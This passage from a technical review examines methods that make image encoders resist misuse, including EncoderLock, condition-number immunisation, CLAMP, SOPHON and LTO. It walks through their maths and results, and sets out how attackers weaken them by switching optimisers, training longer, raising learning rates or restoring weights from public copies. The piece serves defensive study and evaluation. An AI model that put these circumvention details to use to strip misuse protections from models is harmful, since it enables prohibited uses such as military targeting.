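The quality of the generated pictures also matters. Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes it in steps, and more steps usually give a clearer picture. Ding and colleagues varied the number of steps and, separately, added noise to the finished pictures. They used the rewritten prompts throughout and, for a fair comparison, chose locked encoders with about 92% accuracy on the authorised domain.

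| Generated pictures | Prohibited accuracy | Authorised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50 steps, no added noise | 23.69% | 92.86% |
| 20 steps | 25.60% | 92.31% |
| 10 steps | 37.56% | 92.25% |
| 5 steps | 46.25% | 92.71% |
| Added noise, σ = 1 | 32.02% | 91.90% |
| Added noise, σ = 5 | 37.13% | 91.85% |
| Added noise, σ = 10 | 46.30% | 92.20% |

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The owner has little reason to use fewer steps, because even 50 steps take little time compared with building the lock. At the speeds Ding and colleagues measured, 1,000 pictures take about two minutes with 5 steps and 21 minutes with 50.

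The noise results are more worrying. *Probe-Me-Not* doesn't give the units of σ, but if pixel values run from 0 to 255, as is common, noise with a σ of 1 would be almost invisible. Such a small change weakening the lock by eight percentage points would be surprising, and would suggest that the method depends on very fine detail in the generated pictures. Variation between training runs could explain part of the difference.

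### Results on a vision transformer

Ding and colleagues repeated the military test on the Facebook vision transformer. After locking, accuracy on the prohibited domain was 21.56% with labelled images, 18.15% with unlabelled images and 29.26% with only a theme.

The unlabelled lock did slightly better than the supervised one at blocking military vehicles, although the supervised lock preserved more accuracy on the authorised domain. A gap of 3.4 points between single results is too small to show that labels don't help. The theme-only lock was again only moderately weaker than the others, so its success wasn't limited to one small network.

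### What a description leaves undefined

In this experiment, GPT-4's prompts determined what counted as a military vehicle. The first list included a stealth bomber, a "cyberpunk hoverbike", a ceremonial cannon and an armoured medical vehicle with a red cross. The rewritten list still had a healthcare unit, though many owners would want their encoder to keep recognising ambulances. Somebody could easily check ten prompts by hand, but they would need to know which vehicles the owner wanted to prohibit.

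The owner's rules may not settle what counts as military use. Meta's DINOv3 licence defines "Sanctions" and "Trade Controls" but not "military". It also restricts what people do with the encoder, whereas a lock can respond only to what is in the picture. A lock against military images would therefore hinder a museum that sorts old photographs of tanks for non-military purposes, and it might hardly affect an army that sorts photographs of ordinary trucks.

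Existing datasets divide vehicles into classes differently. *Military and Civilian Vehicles Classification* (Singal and Rao, 2021) contains 6,772 images, including military trucks, tanks, aircraft and helicopters, as well as civilian cars and aircraft. leibnitz-lab's *military_vehicles* has a separate folder for each model, even for similar infantry fighting vehicles such as the BMP-1 and BMP-2. A lock that stops a probe from telling tanks from trucks may be too weak for either of these tasks, or aimed in the wrong direction.

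The lock may not stop a new head from distinguishing military vehicles from civilian ones. The contrastive loss makes prohibited images resemble one another, but it doesn't make them resemble anything else. If every military vehicle ended up with nearly the same vector, far from those of ordinary cars, a new head could easily detect military vehicles, though it couldn't identify their types. Detection may be the more useful ability for someone building a weapon. The military test in *Probe-Me-Not* measures only how well a head sorts military vehicles into types, so it can't show whether the lock blocks detection or makes it easier.

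Ding and colleagues acknowledge that the owner has to specify the prohibited domain. They suggest that language models that detect toxic content could eventually identify harmful themes automatically. That would save the owner work but leave more of the decision to a model.

Pictures generated from even a well-chosen theme may differ from real photographs. *When Model Knowledge meets Diffusion Model* (2025) studies the related problem of replacing a classifier's training images when they are no longer available. It finds that pictures from a text-to-image model are likely to stray from the original data without guidance, so it guides the generator with a classifier trained on the original images. An owner with only a theme can't use this method because they have no such classifier for the prohibited domain.

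The same owner can't measure whether the lock has worked. Ding and colleagues had real labelled photographs to test with, so they could see that the rewritten prompts brought accuracy down to 23.69%, while the hand-written ones left it at 41.81%. An owner who tested only on generated pictures could mistake the weaker lock for a good one. Collecting and labelling a few hundred real photographs for testing would avoid this, and would be worthwhile even if the owner couldn't gather enough to build the lock.

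## Making the probe learn slowly

EncoderLock tries to remove the differences between prohibited classes from the feature vectors. An owner could instead keep those differences but make them slow for a new head to learn, which is a kind of immunisation against later harmful training. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024), a paper on language models, describes immunisation in terms of the attacker's training budget. By that standard, a defence can succeed even if the harmful task remains possible, as long as learning it takes more training than the attacker's budget allows.

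*Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (Zheng, Bai and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to probing. It changes the encoder so that the features of prohibited images have a high condition number, which slows the training of a probe by gradient descent.

### Why a high condition number slows training

The feature vectors of the training images form the rows of a matrix Z. The singular values of Z measure how far the vectors extend along a set of perpendicular directions. The condition number of Z is the largest singular value divided by the smallest, so it is 1 if the vectors extend equally in every direction and large if they extend much farther in some directions than in others.

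The speed of training depends on the square of this number. A linear head with weights w has the squared error ‖Zw − Y‖², where Y holds the correct answers. The curvature of this error comes from the matrix ZᵀZ, known as the Hessian (leaving out a constant factor of 2). Its singular values σ are the squares of those of Z, and its condition number is:

κ = σmax / σmin

A feature matrix with a condition number of 10 therefore has a κ of 100. Zheng and colleagues use κ, and from here on "condition number" means κ.

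Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights downhill, by the slope times a learning rate η. The distance from the best weights splits into separate components, one for each direction, and each step multiplies component i by 1 − ησᵢ. The learning rate has to stay below 2/σmax, or the component in the steepest direction will grow instead of shrinking. With η = 1/σmax, one step removes the steepest component completely, but the component in the flattest direction shrinks only by this factor:

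1 − σmin/σmax = 1 − 1/κ

At a condition number of 10, each step leaves 90% of the slowest component, so shrinking it tenfold takes about 22 steps. At 1,000, each step leaves 99.9%, and the same reduction takes about 2,300 steps. The best constant learning rate only about halves these step counts.

Zheng and colleagues rely on a standard result of this kind:

‖w_t − w\*‖² ≤ (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ · ‖w₀ − w\*‖²

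Here w₀ is the starting point, w_t is the head after t steps and w\* is the best head. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) point out in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* that this is only an upper limit on the remaining error. They argue that a high condition number is necessary but not sufficient for slow training, because the attacker can still make fast progress if the loss is steep near the released weights. Their method, which is for language models, therefore also flattens the harmful loss around those weights.

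The lock slows the attacker's probe only if the useful differences between classes lie in the flat directions of the features, and the condition number doesn't measure whether they do. Suppose the features have one steep direction and one flat one, with a condition number of 1,000. If tanks and trucks differ in the steep direction, the probe learns to separate them almost at once and hardly needs the flat one. A given error in the weights also adds 1,000 times less to the loss in the flat direction than in the steep one.

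### What counts as an immunised model

Zheng and colleagues define immunisation for a very simple encoder, a square matrix θ that multiplies the numbers in each input and returns a vector of the same length. Let X_S be the authorised inputs and X_T the prohibited ones, one per row, and let K_S = X_SᵀX_S and K_T = X_TᵀX_T. A linear head on the encoder's output then has the Hessian H_S = θᵀK_Sθ for the authorised task and H_T = θᵀK_Tθ for the prohibited one. The encoder is immunised if it meets three conditions:

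- κ(H_T) is much greater than κ(K_T), so probing on the prohibited task is harder with the encoder than on the raw inputs.
- κ(H_S) is no greater than κ(K_S), so probing on the authorised task is no harder than on the raw inputs.
- The best head for the authorised task does about as well as it would with an encoder trained only for that task.

None of these conditions limits the accuracy a probe can eventually reach on the prohibited task, and with this simple encoder that accuracy need not fall at all. A head w on the encoder's output computes Xθw, which is what the head θw would compute on the raw inputs. If θ is invertible, every linear head that works on the raw inputs has an equivalent on the encoded ones. Zheng and colleagues use this to show that an invertible encoder meets the third condition exactly, but such an encoder preserves the prohibited task's information just as well.

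### The two regularisers

A regulariser is an extra term in the training loss that favours some property of the model. The method uses two of them:

L = L_S + λ_T · R_ill(H_T) + λ_S · R_well(H_S)

L_S is the error on the authorised task, and the two λ values set the strength of each term. R_ill worsens the conditioning of the prohibited task, and R_well keeps the authorised task well conditioned:

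R_ill(H) = 2 / (average of σᵢ² − σmin²)

R_well(H) = (σmax² − average of σᵢ²) / 2

Suppose H has the singular values 10, 4 and 1. Their squares average 39, so R_well is (100 − 39)/2 = 30.5. Training can reduce R_well by bringing the largest value closer to the others, and it reaches zero when all three are equal. R_ill is 2/(39 − 1) = 0.053, and training can reduce it by widening the gap between the average and the smallest square.

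Neither regulariser uses class labels, since the Hessian depends only on the feature vectors. An owner with unlabelled prohibited images could therefore use this method, as they could the unlabelled version of EncoderLock.

Zheng and colleagues prove that a small enough training step on R_ill raises the prohibited condition number, and that a small enough step on R_well lowers the authorised one. The proofs apply to the linear encoder and assume that the smallest nonzero singular value of H_T and the largest singular value of H_S are unique. They also assume that each step first multiplies the regulariser's gradient by the inverse of K_T or K_S.

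Each proof also covers one regulariser alone, whereas training applies both regularisers alongside the ordinary error. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees may not hold in combination, and that the balance between the two tasks depends on choosing suitable λ values.

The size of the change isn't guaranteed either. If the smallest singular value in the example fell from 1 to 0.1, the condition number would rise from 10 to 100, but R_ill would fall by less than 2%. A fall in the regulariser is therefore a poor guide to the protection gained, so the owner needs to measure the condition number itself.

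### How the two domains must differ

The same encoder processes both domains, so the owner can't set their condition numbers independently. If K_T and K_S are equal, the two tasks have the same condition number with any encoder. Zheng and colleagues go further, using the angles between the datasets' main directions. They conclude that if those directions coincide, in the same order of size, no encoder can make one task as badly conditioned as possible and the other as well conditioned as possible.

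Aligned directions don't rule out useful immunisation, though. Suppose K_S has the singular values 100 and 1, and K_T has 2 and 1 along the same two directions. An encoder that shrinks the first direction tenfold divides its singular value by 100 in both domains:

| Domain | Before | After | κ before | κ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised | 100 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 100 | 1 |
| Prohibited | 2 and 1 | 0.02 and 1 | 2 | 50 |

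This encoder meets all three conditions even though the two datasets have exactly the same main directions. It works because the datasets spread along those directions in different proportions.

A short calculation gives the exact limit for a linear encoder. For every direction, divide the prohibited data's squared extent by that of the authorised data. An encoder rescales both in the same way, so it can't change these ratios. It follows that:

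κ(H_T) / κ(H_S) ≤ largest ratio / smallest ratio

In the example the ratios are 0.02 and 1, so the limit is 50, which the encoder reaches. If every ratio is close to 1, the owner can't slow the prohibited task much without slowing the authorised one too. This limit doesn't apply to a deep network, because it can treat different images in different ways, but it still depends on some difference between the domains.

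### Results on linear models and deep networks

Zheng and colleagues first tested linear encoders. One experiment used a table of house sales with 79 input values per house. The authorised task was to predict lot size and the prohibited one was to predict sale price, using houses from different planning zones. Another experiment used MNIST, with 90 pairings of yes-or-no digit tasks.

They then immunised two deep networks, ResNet-18 and a vision transformer (ViT), with ImageNet as the authorised domain. The prohibited domain was either Stanford Cars, which has photographs of 196 car models, or Country211, where the task is to name the country shown. They retrained only the last two convolutional blocks of ResNet-18 and the last block of the ViT.

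The table shows how many times larger or smaller each condition number became, compared with the raw inputs for the linear encoders and with the encoder before immunisation for the deep networks.

| Encoder | Prohibited task | Prohibited κ | Authorised κ | Authorised accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Sale price | × 18.9 | × 0.05 | – |
| Linear | MNIST digit | × 6.3 | × 0.15 | – |
| ResNet-18 | Stanford Cars | × 2.4 | × 0.70 | 68.2% → 62.4% |
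| ResNet-18 | Country211 | × 3.3 | × 0.40 | 68.2% → 65.0% |
| ViT | Stanford Cars | × 7.9 | × 0.32 | 81.8% → 82.8% |
| ViT | Country211 | × 20.9 | × 0.70 | 81.8% → 83.2% |

The condition numbers moved in the intended direction in every case. Both regularisers mattered. On the house data, R_ill alone made the prohibited condition number 90 times larger, but it also made the authorised one 72 times larger. Directly optimising the difference between the condition numbers, without the regularisers, failed on 32 of the 90 MNIST pairs, while the full method succeeded on all of them.

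Zheng and colleagues' main score is the prohibited change divided by the authorised change, which is 356 on the house data and 70 on MNIST. This score makes the protection look stronger than it is, because much of it comes from making the authorised task easier, and only the prohibited change matters to an attacker. If the number of training steps grows in proportion to the condition number, someone probing the immunised ResNet-18 for car models needs about 2.4 times as many steps as before. That is a small obstacle for a method that lowered ImageNet accuracy by nearly six percentage points. The transformer results are much better, with a larger slowdown and no loss of accuracy.

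The deep-network condition numbers are also approximate. To save memory, Zheng and colleagues calculated them on groups of 100 images and averaged the results over 20 groups. ResNet-18's feature vectors have 512 numbers and the transformer's have 768, but 100 vectors can span at most 100 independent directions. The flattest directions of the full dataset, which determine its condition number, may not appear in such a small group.

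They also trained probes on Stanford Cars. On both networks, their method gave the lowest accuracy of those they compared, and they take this as evidence that the probes learned more slowly.

### CLAMP and shrinking steps

An attacker can respond to slow training by training for longer. Sarker, Ibn Abdul Hakim and colleagues (2026), in *Immunizing Models Against Harmful Long-Horizon Fine-Tuning via Contractive Optimization Dynamics*, argue that earlier defences are designed for short attacks, whereas real users run thousands of updates. Their method, CLAMP, is meant to make each step of harmful training smaller than the one before. It simulates the start of an attack, uses those simulated steps to predict how much the attacker could ever improve, and changes the model to minimise that predicted improvement. A second term shapes the curvature of the loss along the directions in which harmful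 training would move the model.

Shrinking steps can limit the total distance that training covers. In the simplest case, the first step has length d and each later step is at most c times as long as the previous one, with c below 1. Adding up the steps gives:

total distance ≤ d + cd + c²d + … = d / (1 − c)

If c is 0.9, the attacker can never move further than ten times the length of the first step. The ratio of each step's length to the previous one's has to stay below some fixed number less than 1, because steps that only keep shrinking, such as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, can add up to an unlimited distance.

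The limit protects the model only if every good solution is further away than training can reach. Successful training also takes smaller steps as it approaches its goal. In the earlier example with a condition number of 10, each step in the flattest direction is 0.9 times the previous one, so the steps add up to ten times the first step, which is exactly the distance to the best head. A different learning rate changes d and c, so a limit the owner calculates for one training recipe may not hold for another.

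A linear probe also can't be trapped partway through training. With the encoder frozen, the usual loss for a linear head is convex, so it has no poor local minima, and gradient descent with a suitable learning rate will keep approaching the lowest loss. CLAMP can delay that, or change the features so that even the best head is worse. *Model Immunization by Trapping Harmful Finetuning* proposes deliberate traps because the protection from a high condition number may not last. Traps are better suited to full fine-tuning, where the encoder's weights also change and the loss can have poor local minima.

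Sarker and colleagues report that CLAMP withstands long training in image classifiers, image generators and language models, and that the models remain useful for permitted tasks. Li and colleagues measured CLAMP's effect on probes for a ResNet-18 encoder, using the original training recipe. Average accuracy fell from 42.71% to 33.54% on Flowers-102 (102 kinds of flower) and from 29.48% to 27.99% on Food-101 (101 dishes). The probe retained about 78% of its above-chance accuracy on flowers and 95% on food. The effect was larger on Stanford Cars, where the relative drop was 38.05%.

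### The November 2026 re-test

Li and colleagues then tested whether the protection survives ordinary changes to how an attacker trains the probe. They compared probes on the immunised encoder with probes on the original, using the same training recipe for both. They reported the relative drop in accuracy, averaged over five points during 50 passes through the data.

For the condition-number method, they switched to another common optimiser, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight, so differences in scale between features slow training less. The original recipe was already fair, since they had chosen the best learning rate for each dataset. VMMRdb-196 is another set of photographs of 196 kinds of vehicle from the internet.

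| Dataset | Original recipe: unprotected | Original recipe: immunised | Relative drop | Other optimiser: unprotected | Other optimiser: immunised | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Cars | 28.28% | 22.67% | 20.99% | 35.60% | 30.44% | 14.54% |
| Food-101 | 47.67% | 45.52% | 4.65% | 49.55% | 48.09% | 2.92% |
| Flowers-102 | 75.16% | 71.15% | 5.61% | 78.55% | 77.84% | 0.93% |
| VMMRdb-196 | 11.72% | 7.78% | 35.58% | 17.26% | 15.56% | 10.09% |

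The relative drop shrank on all four datasets and almost disappeared on Flowers-102. On every dataset, a probe trained on the immunised encoder with the new optimiser was more accurate than one trained on the unprotected encoder with the original recipe, so an attacker who switched optimisers would gain more accuracy than the immunisation had removed.

CLAMP was also less effective when the attacker used a higher learning rate. At ten times the original rate, the relative drop in accuracy it caused on Stanford Cars was 23.19%, compared with 38.05% before. On Flowers-102 it was only 6.87%, compared with 20.58%. Without any protection, the original recipe reached only 42.71% accuracy on Flowers-102, compared with 75.16% for the recipe in the condition-number tests, although both used a ResNet-18. Much of CLAMP's apparent effect may therefore have come from the probe not having had enough time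 to learn.

The re-test also covered the case where the owner has no real prohibited images. Li and colleagues repeated the condition-number method with images generated from the class names, then probed the encoder with real photographs. The relative drop was 6.71% on Stanford Cars and 6.45% on VMMRdb-196, far below the results with real images. On Flowers-102 it was −4.98%, meaning that the protected encoder was slightly more useful to the attacker than the original. The theme-only version of EncoderLock did much better in its developers' own test, but on a different task and with a different method.

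Li and colleagues found that how well two methods slow a probe depends heavily on the attacker's training recipe. They cite EncoderLock as related work but did not test it, so their results don't show whether it has the same weakness.

### Missing information and slow learning

A probe can fail because the features lack the class information or because it takes too long to learn. Suppose only one feature separates tanks from trucks. If the lock multiplies that feature by zero, no head can do better than guessing. If the lock multiplies it by 0.01 instead, a head can still recover the information by making the corresponding weight 100 times larger. However, the feature's contribution to the loss's curvature falls by a factor of 10,000, so ordinary gradient descent may take thousands of times as many steps to learn that weight.

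The two cases can look identical after a short training run, but they respond differently to more effort:

| Change by the attacker | Information missing | Information slow to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Train for longer | No lasting gain | Accuracy keeps rising |
| Use a better-suited optimiser | No lasting gain | Accuracy rises sooner |
| Calculate the best linear head directly | Still at chance | Accuracy recovers, if a linear head is enough |

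The Flowers-102 result for the condition-number method belongs in the last column. Under the original recipe, the immunised encoder trailed the unprotected one on average over the 50 passes but finished slightly ahead, at 78.73% against 78.11%. It still trailed at the end on Stanford Cars (28.08% against 32.95%) and VMMRdb-196 (10.81% against 14.70%). Both gaps were smaller in relative terms than their averages over the whole run, so the probes were catching up. A gap remained with the other optimiser, so immunisation may also have removed some information about the vehicles, but longer training or a direct calculation would be needed to find out.

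Slowness is a particularly weak defence against probing because each training step takes little computation. The attacker runs every image through the encoder once and stores the vectors. With 512 features and 196 classes, a training step on a batch of 128 vectors then takes roughly 50 million arithmetic operations, and an ordinary computer can do 100,000 such steps in a few minutes. With the squared error used in the theory of Zheng and colleagues, the attacker doesn't even need gradient descent and can find the best linear head by solving a set of 512 equations for each class.

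Information that a probe learns slowly can be lost if a service returns its feature vectors at low precision, because rounding can erase small differences. In half precision, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers around 100 are 0.0625 apart, so 100.00 and 100.02 both become 100. An attacker who has the weights can avoid this by running the encoder at higher precision, but someone who sees only the rounded vectors can't recover the difference from them.

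EncoderLock's results don't yet fit clearly into either case. The supervised lock apparently merges many of the prohibited classes, but the heads that seem to have predicted the same class for every image may just have failed to train. Accuracy also stayed low when the attacker had more data, but more data doesn't correct a badly scaled feature, so this result doesn't distinguish the two cases.

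## When the whole encoder can be retrained

Someone who holds the encoder's weights isn't limited to probing, and can use full fine-tuning to retrain the encoder itself on prohibited images.

If a locked encoder gives tanks and trucks the same vector, no head can separate them. But photographs of the two still differ, so full fine-tuning can teach the encoder to tell them apart again. The owner can only make this relearning slow or difficult. There is no point in making it harder than training from scratch, which the user can always do instead.

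Retraining the whole encoder may undo EncoderLock fairly easily. EncoderLock leaves more than 99% of the weights at their original values, so fine-tuning would start from a mostly intact encoder, and the user wouldn't need to know which weights had changed. But the few changes can be large. Nobody seems to have published a test. Ding and colleagues exclude attackers who can retrain the encoder from their threat model, and Hong and colleagues leave EncoderLock out of their benchmark, NTLBench. Non-transferable pruning, an earlier method from some of EncoderLock's developers, was tested against full fine-tuning, but it can remove most of a network's weights, so the results may not apply to EncoderLock.

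### The public DINO encoder

The Facebook vision transformer in EncoderLock's most realistic test is DINO, which learned from ImageNet photographs without labels. Meta offers the original weights on the model-sharing site Hugging Face as *dino-vits16*, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people copy and modify them. Other developers have made copies, such as kerasformers' *dino-vits16*, a conversion that runs in three common software frameworks.

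Replacing the official file with a locked version would therefore achieve little. Anyone who wanted to classify tanks could use an unlocked copy. They could even compare the two files, find every changed weight and restore it.

The DINO test shows that the locking method can work on a transformer trained without labels, as long as the user only probes it. Besides the military test, Ding and colleagues locked DINO against four other datasets, with ImageNette as the authorised domain and a single-layer head. Accuracy on ImageNette was 87.26% before locking. Retained skill is calculated from their accuracies.

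| Prohibited domain | Before | After | Retained skill | ImageNette after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | 73.50% | 10.53% | 1% | 86.80% |
| CIFAR-100 | 53.31% | 12.07% | 21% | 82.62% |
| CIFAR-10 | 74.99% | 36.70% | 41% | 86.83% |
| MNIST | 92.06% | 47.56% | 46% | 85.20% |

The test doesn't show that EncoderLock can protect DINO itself, or any other encoder whose weights users hold. To protect such an encoder, the owner would have to lock it before anyone else had a copy, and the lock would have to survive retraining.

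### Training against a simulated attacker

In *Self-Destructing Models*, Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) proposed training public models to be harder to retrain for harmful uses while keeping their useful abilities. In a small experiment, they trained a language model similar to BERT so that it could still identify people's professions from text but was hard to retrain to identify their gender.

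Their method draws on meta-learning, which trains a model to change how it will respond to later training. A well-known example is model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), published by Finn, Abbeel and Levine in 2017. MAML searches for starting weights from which a few training steps lead to good results on a new task. A defender can reverse this goal and search for starting weights from which training on a prohibited task leads to poor results.

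*SOPHON* (Deng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) applied this approach to image models. The paper credits MAML but doesn't cite the work on self-destructing models, which uses a closely related method.

SOPHON tries to minimise:

−(error on prohibited images after fine-tuning) + μ × (error on authorised images)

The constant μ balances the two goals. Unlike non-transferable learning (NTL), SOPHON measures the prohibited error after fine-tuning. Suppose two models both have 10% accuracy on prohibited images, but 50 training steps would raise the first to 60% and the second to only 12%. NTL's error term would score them equally, whereas SOPHON's would score the second as better.

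No formula gives the error after fine-tuning, so SOPHON has to simulate the attack. Its suppression loop works as follows:

1. Copy the model and choose a random attack. The learning rate is one of five values from 0.000001 to 0.01, the batch size is between 50 and 250, and the attacker either keeps the last layer or replaces it with a random one.
2. Fine-tune all of the copy's weights on prohibited images for 50 steps.
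3. After each step, measure the copy's performance on other prohibited images.
4. Combine these measurements and adjust the original model so that the same attack would work less well.

Computing the last step exactly would require tracing how each starting weight affects all 50 updates, which involves second derivatives and a lot of computation. SOPHON uses MAML's standard shortcut, which calculates gradients at the fine-tuned copy's weights and applies them to the original model. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that this may be less accurate.

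The suppression loop can also damage performance on authorised images. A second loop repairs this damage through ordinary training on those images. By default, SOPHON alternates between the two loops 800 times.

### Why maximising the ordinary loss is unstable

The suppression loop needs a loss that pushes the model towards bad predictions. Simply maximising cross-entropy can make training unstable. If the model gives the correct class a probability of p, the slope of the loss with respect to the model's score for that class has size 1 − p, so the push grows as the model gets worse, and the loss has no upper limit. In Deng and colleagues' trial runs, the loss jumped suddenly or stopped being a valid number.

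SOPHON can use either of two alternatives:

- **Inverse cross-entropy** minimises −log(1 − p), which pushes the probability of the correct class towards zero.
- **The uniform loss** pushes the model to give every class the same probability, as if it were guessing.

The table shows how hard each loss pushes down the correct class's score when there are ten classes. A negative number means the loss pushes the score back up.

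| Probability of correct class | Maximising cross-entropy | Inverse cross-entropy | Uniform loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | −0.09 |

Both alternatives produce large gradients while the model is accurate and small ones once it performs badly. Deng and colleagues used them in more than 200 runs and saw no instability.

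They suggest choosing between the two losses according to how much the owner wants to block. With photographs of faces, inverse cross-entropy could target classification by race while leaving other tasks, such as identifying gender, intact. The uniform loss ignores labels, so it would suppress every kind of classification on those faces. They don't report testing this difference. The owner still has to collect labels when using the uniform loss, because the simulated attacker needs them for fine-tuning.

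SOPHON's third loss is for diffusion models, which generate pictures by predicting noise and removing it. This loss trains the model to predict zero noise on prohibited images. After 20 passes of fine-tuning on faces, a protected generator had an error of 0.705, compared with 0.479 for one trained from scratch.

### Accuracy after fine-tuning

In the main classification tests, Deng and colleagues trained CAFormer, a network with 53.9 million weights, on ImageNette, where the unprotected model scored 99.6%. They protected a separate copy against each of five prohibited datasets and fine-tuned each copy for 20 passes through the data. One of the five, CINIC-10, extends CIFAR-10 with photographs from ImageNet.

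| Prohibited domain | Trained from scratch | Unprotected, fine-tuned | SOPHON, fine-tuned | ImageNette with SOPHON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 62.7% | 84.9% | 14.3% | 96.2% |
| CINIC-10 | 51.3% | 74.4% | 8.8% | 97.6% |
| STL-10 | 46.3% | 71.7% | 11.0% | 97.4% |
| MNIST | 98.4% | 99.0% | 11.8% | 97.6% |
| SVHN | 84.8% | 93.2% | 19.6% | 97.8% |

After fine-tuning, the protected models were far less accurate than models trained from scratch. On SVHN, accuracy was 19.6% in all five runs at every reported point after the first pass. That is the share of test images labeled 1, so the model was probably giving every image the same label. This fits SOPHON's design, which is intended to trap the model at a poor solution that is hard to escape through further training.

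SOPHON's protection also held for three ways of fine-tuning on CIFAR-10. Training all the weights raised accuracy to 15.2%. Replacing the last layer and then training everything gave 13.3%, and training only the new last layer gave 10.4%. NTL protected the model much less well, with accuracy reaching 84.4%, 86.7% and 56.2% in the same tests. The result from training only the last layer is weaker evidence for SOPHON, because this method was too slow even for the unprotected model, which had reached only 44.5% and was still improving.

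The choice of network made little difference to SOPHON's protection. Across CAFormer, three ResNets and a VGG network, protected models reached between 11.9% and 18.0% accuracy when fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. But with ResNet-18, fine-tuning the unprotected model gave only 71.5%, slightly less than the 72.1% from training from scratch, so pretraining had given the attacker no advantage for SOPHON to remove.

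Deng and colleagues also say that they used half of the prohibited training images to build the protection and gave the attacker only the other half. But they report 250 steps of 200 images per pass on CIFAR-10, which is 50,000 images, the whole training set rather than half of it. If the two halves overlapped, the test was less independent than they describe.

### Learning rates

The results vary more with the learning rate. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10 after 20 passes.

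| Learning rate | Trained from scratch | Unprotected, fine-tuned | SOPHON, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | 39.7% | 63.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.00001 | 43.5% | 74.0% | 0.9% |
| 0.0001 | 54.9% | 84.8% | 8.9% |
| 0.001 | 58.7% | 87.2% | 10.0% |
| 0.01 | 62.8% | 41.9% | 39.2% |

An accuracy of 1% may be weaker protection than it appears. Guessing would score about 10%, so to be wrong that consistently, the model must still recognise the images, and an attacker might be able to recover that information.

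At the highest learning rate, the protected model averaged 39.2%, but its five runs varied widely. The standard deviation was 34.8 percentage points, so at least one run must have ended above 50%. Deng and colleagues consider this rate too high for fine-tuning in general, and the unprotected model also did badly with it. But an attacker can repeat the training and keep the best result.

### Longer training

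Changing the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, weakened SOPHON much more. Deng and colleagues tested five optimisers on CIFAR-10. With three of them, accuracy was still rising after 20 passes, so the researchers continued those runs for another 30.

| Optimiser | Trained from scratch, 20 passes | Unprotected, 20 passes | SOPHON, 20 passes | SOPHON, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
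| Momentum | 62.2% | 85.0% | 10.6% | – |
| Nesterov | 62.6% | 84.9% | 10.4% | – |
| Adagrad | 64.2% | 84.6% | 22.2% | 49.8% |
| Adadelta | 64.4% | 87.3% | 56.4% | 78.8% |
| Adam | 63.5% | 89.9% | 50.2% | 75.6% |

With Adadelta and Adam, the protected model did much better than training from scratch. Deng and colleagues point out that this took about ten times as long, at 40 to 50 passes compared with three or four. But training from scratch had nearly levelled off in the mid-60s, so the extra time gave the attacker a better classifier. Under Deng and colleagues' own definition, this is a partial success for the attacker. Fifty passes is also a modest amount of work for a dataset as small as CIFAR-10.

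SOPHON's simulated attacks used Adam, yet the real attack with Adam still recovered, so an unfamiliar optimiser can't be the only reason SOPHON failed. The length of the attack is a more likely explanation. SOPHON simulated 50 steps, whereas the real attack with Adam stayed at 10% for the first 2,500 steps and only then began to recover. CLAMP, the later method that tries to make harmful training steps shrink, targets this weakness.

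NTLBench, by Hong and colleagues, appears to be the only independent test of SOPHON under full fine-tuning. Fine-tuning raised the protected model's accuracy on prohibited images from 24.8%, which was already well above chance, to 72.9%. Its accuracy on authorised images was 69.5%, compared with 88.2% for an ordinary model. Fine-tuning on authorised images alone raised that figure to as much as 83.8%, so the model probably hadn't finished learning its permitted task. The results therefore show that SOPHON can be hard to reproduce and easy to break in their setup, but they don't show how a well-trained SOPHON model would have performed. Hong and colleagues also note that SOPHON needs a very large number of training passes.

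### Obstructing few-shot learning

An attacker may have only a few labelled images of each prohibited class. Zheng, Yang and Yeh (2024), in *Learning to Obstruct Few-Shot Image Classification over Restricted Classes*, designed a method for this case, called LTO. Like SOPHON, it simulates the attacker's training and then changes the starting weights. Its loss is simpler:

(error on other classes after training) − (error on prohibited classes after training)

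This subtracts an ordinary cross-entropy error, which can grow without limit. LTO may avoid the resulting instability by making only small changes, since the tests generally use the version that has lost about two percentage points of accuracy on the other classes.

The main score is the drop in accuracy on prohibited classes divided by the drop on other classes. A score of 1 means LTO harmed both equally. A score of 7.65 means the prohibited classes lost about 15 points if the others lost 2. The paper's text sometimes gives these ratios as percentages, which makes the effect look smaller than it is.

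Many of the tests used CLIP, a pair of encoders that match images with text. The owner and the attacker each had five labelled images per class, and the attacker used one of three methods. Cross-entropy fine-tuning trains CLIP's weights, CoOp learns the wording of the text prompt as a set of numbers, and Tip-Adapter adds a small component built from the labelled images. When groups of related ImageNet classes were prohibited, LTO's average scores were 7.65 for fine-tuning, 4.58 for CoOp and 5.86 for Tip-Adapter.

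Without the simulated training, the same loss scored lower, at 2.32, 2.73 and 2.75. An existing method for making models forget chosen classes scored lower still on CIFAR-100, at 1.09 against fine-tuning, compared with 11.99 for LTO. Making a model forget a class evidently doesn't ensure that it will be hard to retrain on that class.

LTO becomes weaker when the attacker has more images or trains for longer. Zheng and colleagues tested this on one group of ImageNet classes:

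| Attacker's method | 5 images per class | 20 images per class | 5 images, four times the training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy fine-tuning | 9.93 | 2.82 | 3.64 |
| CoOp | 6.15 | 2.32 | 1.99 |
| Tip-Adapter | 5.92 | 3.76 | 3.16 |

The LTO paper concludes that the attacker needs much more data to recover even part of the lost accuracy. But 20 images per class, which is still very few, removed most of LTO's effect on fine-tuning. LTO also leaves a lot of accuracy in place even before an attack. In one of the paper's examples, accuracy on a prohibited group of devices falls from 92% to 66%, which could still be good enough for many uses.

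### Keeping part of the training secret

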